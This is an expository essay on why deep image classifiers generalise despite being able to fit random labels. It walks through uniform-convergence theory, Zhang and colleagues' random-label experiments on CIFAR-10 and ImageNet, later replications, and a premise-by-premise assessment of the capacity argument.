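# Random Labels, Regularisation and Generalisation in Deep Image Classifiers

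## Training error, test error and the classical account of overfitting

Generalisation is the performance of a trained model on data that was not used to train it. Deep neural networks for image recognition generalise well, although they usually have more parameters than training examples and statistical theory had long implied that such models would generalise poorly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made this mismatch hard to ignore by showing that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels, while the same networks trained on true labels classify new images well. Researchers still disagree about what explains generalisation.

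### Classifiers, training and data

An image classifier is a function from images to labels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is represented by 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and the classifier turns these into one label, such as "frog", from a fixed list. In a neural network, the function consists of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The multipliers in these sums are the network's weights. Training sets the weights after a designer has chosen the architecture, meaning the number, size and wiring of the layers.

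The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The weights start at random values. The procedure takes a small batch of training images and computes a loss, a smooth penalty that is large when the correct class has a low score. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average loss on the current batch and $\eta_t$ is the step size, or learning rate. Training then moves to the next batch, usually making many passes through the whole training set. The goal is to reduce the share of images the classifier gets wrong, but that share changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses the loss as a substitute.

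The experiments repeatedly use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The competition version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for validation and 100,000 for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the object in question. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. A network that fits every original label is therefore fitting mostly correct information.

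### Three errors and a gap

The training error of a classifier is the share of training images it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new image from the same source wrong. Nobody has the whole source, so experimenters estimate the true error with the test error, which is the share of labelled images held back from training that the classifier gets wrong. Theorists define the generalisation gap as the true error minus the training error, and experimenters measure it by using the test error in place of the true error.

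In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021), who also co-wrote the random-label paper, define the generalisation gap so that true error equals training error plus the gap. If training error is zero, true error equals the gap. They also warn that these definitions cover only new data from the same source, so a model with a small gap can still fail badly when conditions change slightly.

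"Generalises well" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one applies. Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, notes that "generalization error" can mean either the test error or the difference between test and training error. Zhang and colleagues use the second meaning. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image has training and test errors of 90 per cent, so its gap is zero even though it is useless. A network with no training errors and a test error of 11 per cent has a much larger gap than one with a training error of 20 per cent and a test error of 22 per cent, but it is the better classifier. In Hsu's view, people care about the test error, while the classical theory is good at controlling the gap. The test error and the gap are equal when the training error is zero, which is one reason the confusion persists.

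### Uniform convergence

When a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its errors on $n$ independent images behave like $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the observed error by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. For 10,000 test images and 95 per cent confidence, that is 1.2 percentage points. Test error is therefore a good estimate of true error, as long as nobody used the test images to choose the classifier.

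Training error lacks this protection because the same images are used to choose the classifier and to score it. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives the extreme example of a lookup table that returns the stored label for each training image and the number 17 for anything else. Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on every new image because 17 is not a label.

The classical remedy is to bound the gap between training error and true error for every classifier that training might return. A class of models has uniform convergence if, given enough data, this gap is small for all its members at once, with high probability. The bound then holds for whichever member training returns, regardless of the training method. Telgarsky calls this a brute-force approach, since it may cover far more classifiers than necessary.

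For a finite class $H$ the argument takes two steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, any one classifier has a gap above $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $|H|$ classifiers does so is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every classifier in $H$,

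$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so a class can be very large before the bound suffers. A deep network is larger still. Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 a small version of Inception, a well-known image architecture, with 1,649,402 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the network has at most $2^{32 \times 1{,}649{,}402}$ settings, and hence at most that many classifiers. The logarithm works out as follows:

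$$\ln|H| \le 32 \times 1{,}649{,}402 \times \ln 2 \approx 36.6 \text{ million}$$

With $n = 50{,}000$, the bound is $\sqrt{36.6\text{ million}/100{,}000}$, or about 19. (The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term, about 3 at 95 per cent confidence, is negligible.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 on the gap is vacuous.

Small changes to the calculation would not make this bound useful. Storing each weight in a single bit would still leave it above 3. Textbooks also differ over constants, but this does not affect the conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), for example, has $2|H|$ in place of $|H|$ because its version of the theorem covers gaps in both directions. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points for this network would require about 1.8 billion training images. With 50,000 images, the same guarantee would be possible only for a network of at most roughly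 45 weights.

### Underfitting and overfitting

The classical trade-off is that a larger class raises the bound but lowers training error, because a richer class contains a classifier that fits the data more closely. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain it by splitting true error into two parts. The approximation error is the true error of the best classifier in the class, and the estimation error is the amount by which the learned classifier's true error exceeds it. Underfitting occurs when the class is too poor to contain a good classifier, and overfitting when it is so rich that the learned classifier fits the accidents of the sample along with the pattern. In the textbook picture, true error plotted against richness forms a U, with the right model at the bottom. On this account, a model that interpolates, meaning that it fits every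 training example including any with wrong labels, is well up the right-hand side.

The richness of a class of models is generally called its capacity, which is roughly the number of different labellings of a sample that the class can fit. Counting the models does not work in general, because a class with real-valued weights contains infinitely many.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is based on counting labellings instead of models. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of $m$ points if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to label them, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all in a row) in all eight ways, but they can't separate any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension often grows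 with the number of weights, but the two can differ. Zhao gives the example of the sign of $\sin(ax)$, which has one adjustable number, $a$, and infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

For two-label problems, a hypothesis class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With $n$ training images, the bound on the gap between training and test error is then of order $\sqrt{\text{VC dimension}/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Problems with ten labels need a generalisation of the VC dimension, which Sterkenburg and colleagues identify as the Natarajan dimension. For networks of on-off units with $p$ weights, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order $p \log p$. The resulting bound is informative only when there are more training images than weights.

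VC dimension is a worst case over all possible sets of points. Rademacher complexity uses the actual images. Give each of the $n$ training images a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin, and find the classifier in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The average agreement over many rounds of tosses is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

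where $h(x_i)$ is the classifier's output, also $+1$ or $-1$, and "sup" means the best value any member of the class achieves. A class with a single member scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. A class that can produce every labelling of the images scores 1. Telgarsky proves that the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, computed for the classifiers' losses instead of their outputs, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof imagines a second sample and swaps examples between the two by coin toss. If no member of the class can follow the tosses, none can do much better on one sample than on the other.

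Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm and not of the class. Let $A(S)$ be the model that algorithm $A$ returns from training set $S$. Change one example in $S$ to get $S'$, train again, and compare the losses of the two models on some example $z$. The uniform stability of $A$ is the largest difference that any choice of $S$, $S'$ and $z$ can produce:

$$\sup_{S,S',z}\left|\text{loss}(A(S),z) - \text{loss}(A(S'),z)\right|$$

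If no single example can shift the result much, the model cannot depend heavily on which examples happened to be in its sample. Hardt and Recht show that the expected gap between training and test error is no larger than the most that one example can shift the result. The lookup table does badly on this measure, since changing one label flips its answer on that image.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) attributes much of the conventional wisdom about generalisation to VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, but says they were never the only theories available.

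### What regularisation was for

Regularisation was the standard way to use a rich class of models without overfitting. An explicit regulariser is a technique added to training to reduce overfitting. The oldest common one, weight decay, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that training balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small.

In the capacity picture, the penalty restricts training to a smaller part of the class. Hardt and Recht give the example of linear classifiers with a weight vector of length at most $1/\gamma$, on data of length at most $D$. Their VC dimension is about $D^2/\gamma^2$, however many weights there are. Limiting the size of the weights can therefore reduce capacity, as removing weights would.

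If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), adding the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ makes the bowl steeper. Exact minimisation then has uniform stability of at most $4L^2/\mu n$, where $L$ limits how fast the penalised loss can change. More regularisation or more data therefore gives a smaller bound on the gap between training and test error. The theorem does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex, but researchers still expected a model with more weights than examples to overfit without a regulariser.

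### A puzzle from 2014

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) tested the U-shaped curve directly. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and increased the number of hidden units. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and trained with SGD to convergence, with no explicit regulariser. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Beyond that point a larger network cannot fit the training data any better, so under the classical account extra capacity should only increase test error. Instead, test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when weights outnumbered training images, which on MNIST happens at about 455 units.

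The finite-class bound rises over the same range, when it should fall. At 32 bits per weight, it is about 0.88 for the 32-unit network, which is barely informative, and it exceeds 1 at 41 units.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better simply because they could represent the true rule more accurately. They trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the data, then changed the labels to match its predictions. The small network now represented the true rule exactly, so extra units could not improve the approximation. When they trained networks on 2,000 images from each altered set, test error still fell as they added units beyond the number needed for zero training error. They then randomly changed 5 per cent of the labels to try to force overfitting, but saw no significant overfitting. Weight decay helped slightly but did not change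 the trend.

Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the optimiser steers training towards solutions of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights overall, without being explicitly set up to do so. They called this "implicit regularization". The random batches of SGD did not seem essential, since a method that used all the data at each step behaved almost identically. They also thought that most weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly in a large network, though they did not measure this. Their experiments used shallow networks and tiny images, and they said they did not know which kind of complexity the optimiser was keeping low. They had randomised one label in twenty, and two years later Zhang and colleagues randomised all of them.

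## The random-label experiment

### A test borrowed from statistics

Statisticians use randomisation tests to judge whether a result could be an accident. To test a classifier this way, an analyst shuffles the labels so that they no longer have anything to do with the inputs, scores the classifier on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. The null hypothesis, as *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states it, is that data and labels are independent. If it held, the real labels would be just one more shuffle, and the classifier would have no reason to do better on them. In the version in *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), the analyst retrains the classifier after every shuffle and computes

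$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles that score at least as well as the true labels}}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

A small $p$, conventionally below 0.05, is evidence that the classifier has found a real relation.

Zhang and colleagues used the same manipulation on CIFAR-10, where the images and labels were already known to be related, to see how removing that relation would affect training. They trained each architecture on the true labels and again on random ones, with identical settings. Intuitively, training on random labels should stall or slow down sharply, because there is no relation between images and labels to learn.

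In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, an updated republication of the original paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) say the experiment tests effective capacity. Informally, this is the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach with its optimiser and limited compute. It could be much smaller than the capacity of the whole model class, because there might be weight settings that fit any given set of labels but that SGD never finds. The pair of runs also provides a check on theories of generalisation, since a quantity with the same value in both runs can't explain why only one network generalises.

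Each image gets a label drawn independently at random from the ten classes, so about 5,000 of the 50,000 training images keep the right label by chance, though nothing identifies them. Memorising the labels is possible only because they are drawn once, so that an image of a dog labelled "airplane" keeps that label on every pass through the data.

### Six versions of the data

Three versions of the data kept the photographs unchanged. One had the true labels, one had random labels throughout, and one had partly corrupted labels, where each image's label was replaced by a random one with probability $p$.

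The remaining versions altered the images. For "shuffled pixels", Zhang and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same random order. This scrambled all shapes but lost no information, since anyone who knew the order could undo it. For "random pixels", they used a different random order for each image, so an image kept its overall colours and little else. For "Gaussian", they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original data.

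The image versions test whether a convolutional network's architecture keeps it from fitting nonsense. Such a network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, which suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to be related and an object can appear anywhere. If this structure prevents the network from fitting nonsense, it should fail to fit noise.

### Networks and settings

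Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks and two multilayer perceptrons on CIFAR-10. One convolutional network was a small version of Inception, which runs convolutions of different sizes side by side, and had 1.65 million weights. The other was a small version of AlexNet, the architecture that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had two convolutional stages, two fully connected layers of 384 and 192 units, and 1,387,786 weights. In a multilayer perceptron, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. One perceptron had a single hidden layer of 512 units (1,209,866 weights), and the other had three (1,735,178 weights). All four networks were overparameterised, meaning that they had more weights than training examples, with between 24 and 35 weights per training image.

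Each input was a 28-by-28-pixel crop from the centre of an image, normalised individually. Training used SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one (here a factor of 0.9). The learning rate started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and fell by 5 per cent after every epoch (a full pass through the training set). The random-label and random-pixel runs used no weight decay, dropout or other explicit regulariser.

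The ImageNet experiment used the full-size Inception V3 on 299 by 299 pixel images, with 50 machines updating the weights in parallel. The preprocessing and settings came from an existing software package, with no further tuning for the random labels.

### What the networks fitted

These are the accuracies, in per cent, with every explicit regulariser switched off:

| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
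|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, training accuracy barely changes when the labels become random. AlexNet misclassifies 90 of the 50,000 training images, and the one-layer perceptron misclassifies 330. Test accuracy drops to the level of guessing, 10 per cent with ten classes. Inception's generalisation gap grows from 14.25 percentage points to 90.22, although the architecture, optimiser and settings are all unchanged.

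With true labels, the perceptrons classify only about half of the test images correctly, far fewer than Inception, yet they fit random labels about as well as Inception does. So, at least among these four networks, we can't use how well a network fits random labels to predict how well it will classify photographs.

On ImageNet with random labels, Inception V3 got 95.20 per cent of the training images right and roughly 61,500 wrong, so it did not fit the random labels completely. Zhang and colleagues thought that some tuning would probably have produced perfect training accuracy, but they didn't try it. The network still matched more than 1.2 million arbitrary labels drawn from 1,000 classes, where guessing would get about one in a thousand right.

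Inception, a convolutional network, also fitted altered CIFAR-10 images, reaching zero training error with shuffled pixels, random pixels and pure noise. Convolutional structure may well help on photographs, but it does not stop a network from memorising images that look nothing like them.

### How long it took

Zhang and colleagues report that random labels slow training overall by only a small constant factor. At first the loss hardly falls, because the labels have no pattern that the network could learn from the first few batches. The network starts to fit them only after it has trained on the same images several times, but then it converges quickly. In their chart of relative training times for Inception, AlexNet and the one-layer perceptron, training on fully random labels takes at most about four times as long as training on true ones.

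Inception began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than real photographs with random labels, even though it was designed for photographs. Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggested that this may be because noise images differ more from one another. Two photographs of frogs resemble each other, so a network that must label one a truck and the other a cat first has to learn to distinguish them. Two independent noise images of 2,352 numbers each (28 × 28 pixels in three colours) already differ greatly, with a correlation that is typically only about 0.02 in size.

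Later work gives this explanation some support. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many samples a network can fit perfectly. Both perceptrons and convolutional networks fit more samples when Gaussian noise replaced the images. They offer the same explanation, that noisy points in high dimensions lie far apart and are easier to separate, but neither group tested it directly.

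The learning-rate schedule makes the timings harder to interpret. The rate falls by 5 per cent per epoch, so after 50 epochs it is about 8 per cent of its starting value, and a network that begins to fit late takes much smaller steps than one that begins early. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) raises this concern and uses a constant learning rate for its own random-label runs. This does not change what the accuracies in the table show, but the "small constant factor" in training time partly reflects the schedule.

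### Partly corrupted labels

To see what happens between true and fully random labels, Zhang and colleagues raised the corruption probability $p$ from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. A corrupted label is drawn at random from the ten classes, so it is still right one time in ten, and the expected share of wrong labels is $0.9p$. At $p = 0.5$, for example, about 45 per cent of the labels are wrong.

The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of $p$, so training error does not show how much of the data is noise. Test error, however, rose steadily with $p$, from the true-label values (about 14 per cent for Inception, 24 for AlexNet and 49 for the one-layer perceptron) to the 90 per cent of random guessing.

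Test error climbed steadily as more labels were corrupted, whereas a network that merely stored its training set might have done badly on new images as soon as the labels became unreliable. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks pick up whatever signal is left in the labels and fit the rest "using brute-force". That is a reasonable reading of the curves, though final test errors alone can't show whether a network handles clean and corrupted examples differently.

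*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) looks for such a difference during training. It follows a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them, as it trains on CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted. The study measures how many directions in weight space the examples' gradients spread over. For much of training, gradients from corrupted examples spread over more directions than those from clean ones, as one would expect if each wrong label needed its own adjustment. This result comes from a single representative run, and across several runs the signal was weaker for the transformer than for convolutional networks.

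### What the original runs left open, and later repeats

The 2017 experiment covered two data sets and the architectures of its day, all convolutional networks or perceptrons. Its tables give one number per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The missing spread hardly matters for the main result, because variation between runs could not plausibly explain the gap between 10 and 86 per cent. It matters more for small differences, such as AlexNet's 99.82 per cent against the perceptron's 99.34, and for the order in which the networks fitted the different kinds of data.

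Other groups have since filled most of these gaps. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained two other convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, on random labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) and TinyImageNet. Without data augmentation, both networks reached perfect training accuracy on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the ResNet was not significantly slower than with clean labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues then used the network's internal representation of each image to classify test images by the true labels of their 20 nearest neighbours in the training set. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10 this gave 12.4 per cent accuracy, against 40.6 per cent for the same network before training, so fitting the random labels had wiped out information about the true classes that even random weights preserve.

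Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran the closest repeat of the experiment for vision transformers. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it fitted every image, started again from fresh weights with a larger sample, until it failed. After a failure they made three more attempts, and they checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss. Their main data set contained 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, more than the networks could fit. Perceptrons, convolutional networks and vision transformers all fitted random labels up to a limit that grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Convolutional networks fitted the most images per weight. These comparisons include error bars over five trials. The networks could fit significantly fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights, but the 2017 networks had at least 24 weights per image, which was more than they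 needed.

A transformer that never trains on random labels still retains a lot of information about individual images. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ImageNet's true labels, with mild augmentation and weight decay. At the same time, they trained an extra layer to predict a random label for each image, out of 100,000 possible labels, from the network's final internal representation. The extra layer's errors had no influence on the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels correctly. The same kind of layer failed when attached to an untrained network, so the ability came from ordinary training. In the 2017 test, by contrast, the whole network trains on the random labels. Becker and colleagues also ran that test on convolutional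 networks of different widths, and the two measures rose together.

In *Memorization in image classification*, the most direct repeat of the experiment, Attri and Guth (2026) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under three conditions: true labels, random labels and pure-noise images. Each condition had 20 networks that differed only in their initial weights. With random labels, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they were confident but disagreed with each other, and their predictions for any one image were spread evenly over the ten classes. So each run learns its own rule, and the 10 per cent test accuracy in the 2017 table is not the score of a single bad rule implied by the random labels. With true labels, the networks disagreed little on either training or test images.

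Attri and Guth also measured speed, as the number of passes $t$ needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on $n$ images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the formula

$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

fitted well, with $b$ between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions and $a$ at about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for noise images. For the full 50,000 images that works out at about 12, 36 and 31 passes. Random labels take three times as long as true ones, and noise images take a little less time than random labels, so both of the 2017 timing results hold up.

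The formula also implies that random labels need about 59 passes with only 3,125 images, instead of 36. This is surprising, because if a network stored each image and its label separately, adding unrelated images should not change how many times it needs to see each one. Attri and Guth don't know why more images help. Each of these timings comes from a single run, and the noise runs were erratic. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data, networks given 12,500 or more noise images never fitted them all within 100 passes. Noise images also required wider networks than random labels did. They are therefore quicker to fit only if the network is large enough and the settings suit them.

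The modest slowdown may be specific to images. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports a similar test on about 65,000 pieces of text, each randomly assigned one of two labels. Transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network for sequences) needed only a few passes through the data to fit the true labels, but significantly more to fit the random ones.

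### A small network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any target values, a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce exactly those values. The hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. An earlier construction needed on the order of $nd$ weights, which for CIFAR-10 would be over 100 million.

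The network computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\, 0\}$$

where $\langle a, z\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in $z$ with weights $a$. All the hidden units share the same $a$, and each has its own threshold $b_j$ and output weight $w_j$. That makes $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights.

The first of the proof's three steps is to choose a vector $a$ so that the numbers $x_i = \langle a, z_i\rangle$ are all different. Two points $z_i$ and $z_k$ get the same number only if $a$ is perpendicular to $z_i - z_k$. The vectors for which this happens form a subspace of dimension $d-1$, and finitely many such subspaces cannot fill the whole space, so almost any $a$ works. We then number the points so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$.

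The next step is to place one threshold just before each point:

$$b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$$

Hidden unit $j$ then outputs zero for every point before the $j$th and something positive from the $j$th point on.

What remains is to find the output weights. The requirement that $c(z_i) = y_i$ for every $i$ is a system of $n$ linear equations, $Aw = y$, with entries $A_{ij} = \max\{x_i - b_j, 0\}$. By the choice of thresholds, every entry above the diagonal is zero and every entry on the diagonal is positive. A matrix like that is always invertible, so the equations have a solution whatever the labels $y$ are. The first equation contains only $w_1$, the second only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on, so one can solve them from the top down. $\blacksquare$

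Take three points that project to 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \\ w_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives $w_1 = 2$. The second becomes $3 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$. The third becomes $5 - 9 + 0.5w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 10$. Changing the labels changes only the right-hand side, so the same steps still work.

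The fitted function is a zigzag that passes through the three required values, but it reaches 2 at $x = 1.5$ and $-2$ at $x = 2.5$, and beyond the last point it rises with slope 6. The theorem does not constrain the function between the training points, so we can't infer anything about test error from it. The weights can also get large. If the points continue at 4, 5, 6 and so on with alternating labels, the next output weights are $-14$, $18$ and $-22$, and the 50,000th is close to 200,000 in size.

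For CIFAR-10, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 28 \times 28 \times 3 = 2{,}352$, so 102,352 weights suffice. The small Inception has 16 times as many. The network in the theorem has a single output, so this count assumes that the ten classes are coded as ten numbers. Giving each class its own score requires ten sets of output weights but can use the same $a$ and thresholds, for a total of 552,352 weights. This is less than half the number in the smallest network in the experiments.

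The construction needs one hidden unit per training image, so its hidden layer is 50,000 units wide, compared with 512 per layer in the perceptrons. Zhang and colleagues show that a deeper network can be narrower. They divide the line of projected points into intervals and give each interval its own layer, so a network of depth $k$ needs a width of only order $n/k$. The total number of weights is still of order $n + d$.

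The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, and its proof computes them by solving equations, without training. This construction fits nearly one image for every two weights when $n$ is large. Only experiments can show whether SGD finds such weights. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained convolutional networks with weights stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 32, and these networks fitted about one randomly labelled image for every four weights.

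## Capacity and the argument that it does not explain generalisation

In the classical account, a classifier generalises because it comes from a class of limited capacity. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments with random labels that VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability could not explain why image networks generalise. I think the argument is mostly sound, but it does not apply to some theories, which researchers spent the next few years studying.

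### What an architecture can express and what training can reach

The capacity of an architecture is the set of all functions it can produce with some setting of its weights. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) call this representational capacity in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. Zhang and colleagues informally use the term "effective capacity" for only the functions that training can reach.

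Arpit and colleagues turn the informal notion into a definition. Their learning algorithm $A$ is a model together with a complete training recipe, for example a particular architecture trained for 100 epochs by SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. Its effective capacity is

$$EC(A) = \bigcup_{S} A(S)$$

where $S$ ranges over all possible datasets and $A(S)$ is the set of functions that the recipe can return on $S$. (It is a set because the starting weights and the batches are random.) A function counts if training could return it on some dataset, however strange.

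The random-label experiment showed that standard recipes have a large effective capacity, because SGD found functions that fit arbitrary labels. It also exposed a weakness in the definition. The phrase "some dataset" includes randomly labelled datasets, so a recipe's effective capacity is the same whatever data a network trains on. Arpit and colleagues conclude that notions of effective capacity that ignore the dataset are unlikely to explain generalisation, because the data help determine how much a network memorises.

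### Why the number of weights is a poor measure

A short calculation shows how the classifiers $\text{sign}(\sin(ax))$ get an infinite VC dimension from their single weight, $a$. Take the $m$ points $x_j = 10^{-j}$, that is 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and give them any labels. Write $b_j = 0$ where the label is $+1$ and $b_j = 1$ where it is $-1$, and set

$$a = \pi\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i 10^i\right)$$

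The product $ax_j$ is a sum of terms. Those with $i > j$ are $\pi$ times a multiple of ten, which is a whole number of turns and does not affect the sine. The term with $i = j$ is $\pi b_j$. The remaining terms add up to $\pi$ times a number between 0 and 0.12. The sine is therefore positive when $b_j = 0$ and negative when $b_j = 1$, as required. For the labels $+1, -1, -1$, for instance, $a = 1101\pi$, and the three products are $110.1\pi$, $11.01\pi$ and $1.101\pi$, whose sines are positive, negative and negative.

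The capacity comes from the digits of $a$, since each further point needs one more digit. If a computer stores $a$ in 32 bits, the family has at most $2^{32}$ members and can't shatter more than 32 points. Counting weights can also overestimate capacity. The classifiers $\text{sign}((w_1 + \dots + w_{1000})x)$ have a thousand weights but a VC dimension of 1, because the weights affect the output only through their sum.

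A model family has VC dimension at least $N$ if it can fit every labelling of just one set of $N$ points. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) contrasts this with memorisation capacity, the largest $N$ for which a network can fit every set of $N$ distinct points with any values. Memorisation capacity never exceeds VC dimension and can be far smaller. For example, the sine family always gives $x$ and $-x$ opposite labels, so it can't fit even every pair of points. The two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, which has $2n+d$ weights, can fit any $n$ distinct points with any values, so its memorisation capacity is at least $n$.

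### The argument, premise by premise

The argument of Zhang and colleagues has two premises:

1. A quantity that explains why a network generalises must differ between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels.
2. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability do not depend on the labels, so they are the same for both.

It follows that none of the three explains generalisation.

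The first premise relies on the experiment's design, in which only the labels differ between the runs. A bound that uses only quantities the two runs share must hold for both, so for Inception it can't be lower than the random-label run's generalisation gap of 90 percentage points. In their 2021 republication, Zhang and colleagues write that a measure with equal values in the two runs "could not possibly be a good measure of generalization".

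That is slightly too strong, because a factor can be the same in both runs and still be part of the explanation. The architecture is one such factor, and with true labels it makes the difference between Inception's 86 per cent test accuracy and the perceptrons' 50 or so. But a shared factor cannot account for the small gap on its own; the explanation must also include something that involves the labels. Read this way, the argument rules out capacity as a complete explanation but not as part of one.

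The second premise holds for VC dimension because it covers all labellings, and for Rademacher complexity because it replaces the labels with fair coin tosses $\sigma_i$. The bound on the gap uses the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which is also independent of the labels, even though the losses themselves depend on them. For labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the loss is $(1 - y_i h(x_i))/2$, so the labels appear only in the product $\sigma_i y_i$, which is itself a fair coin toss. The Rademacher complexity of the losses is therefore exactly half that of the outputs, whatever the labels are.

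The experiment also gives a lower bound on that complexity. If five of the CIFAR-10 classes are labelled $+1$ and the other five $-1$, a random class becomes a fair coin toss, and a network that gets the class right also gets the sign right. The small AlexNet fitted 99.82 per cent of its random labels, so its agreement with the tosses is at least $2 \times 0.9982 - 1$, or 0.996. Rademacher complexity is an average over many rounds of tosses, and the experiment is only one round. But changing one toss moves the best possible agreement by at most $2/n$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a single round is within about 0.011 of the average with 95 per cent confidence when $n = 50{,}000$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at least 0.985, where the maximum is 1.

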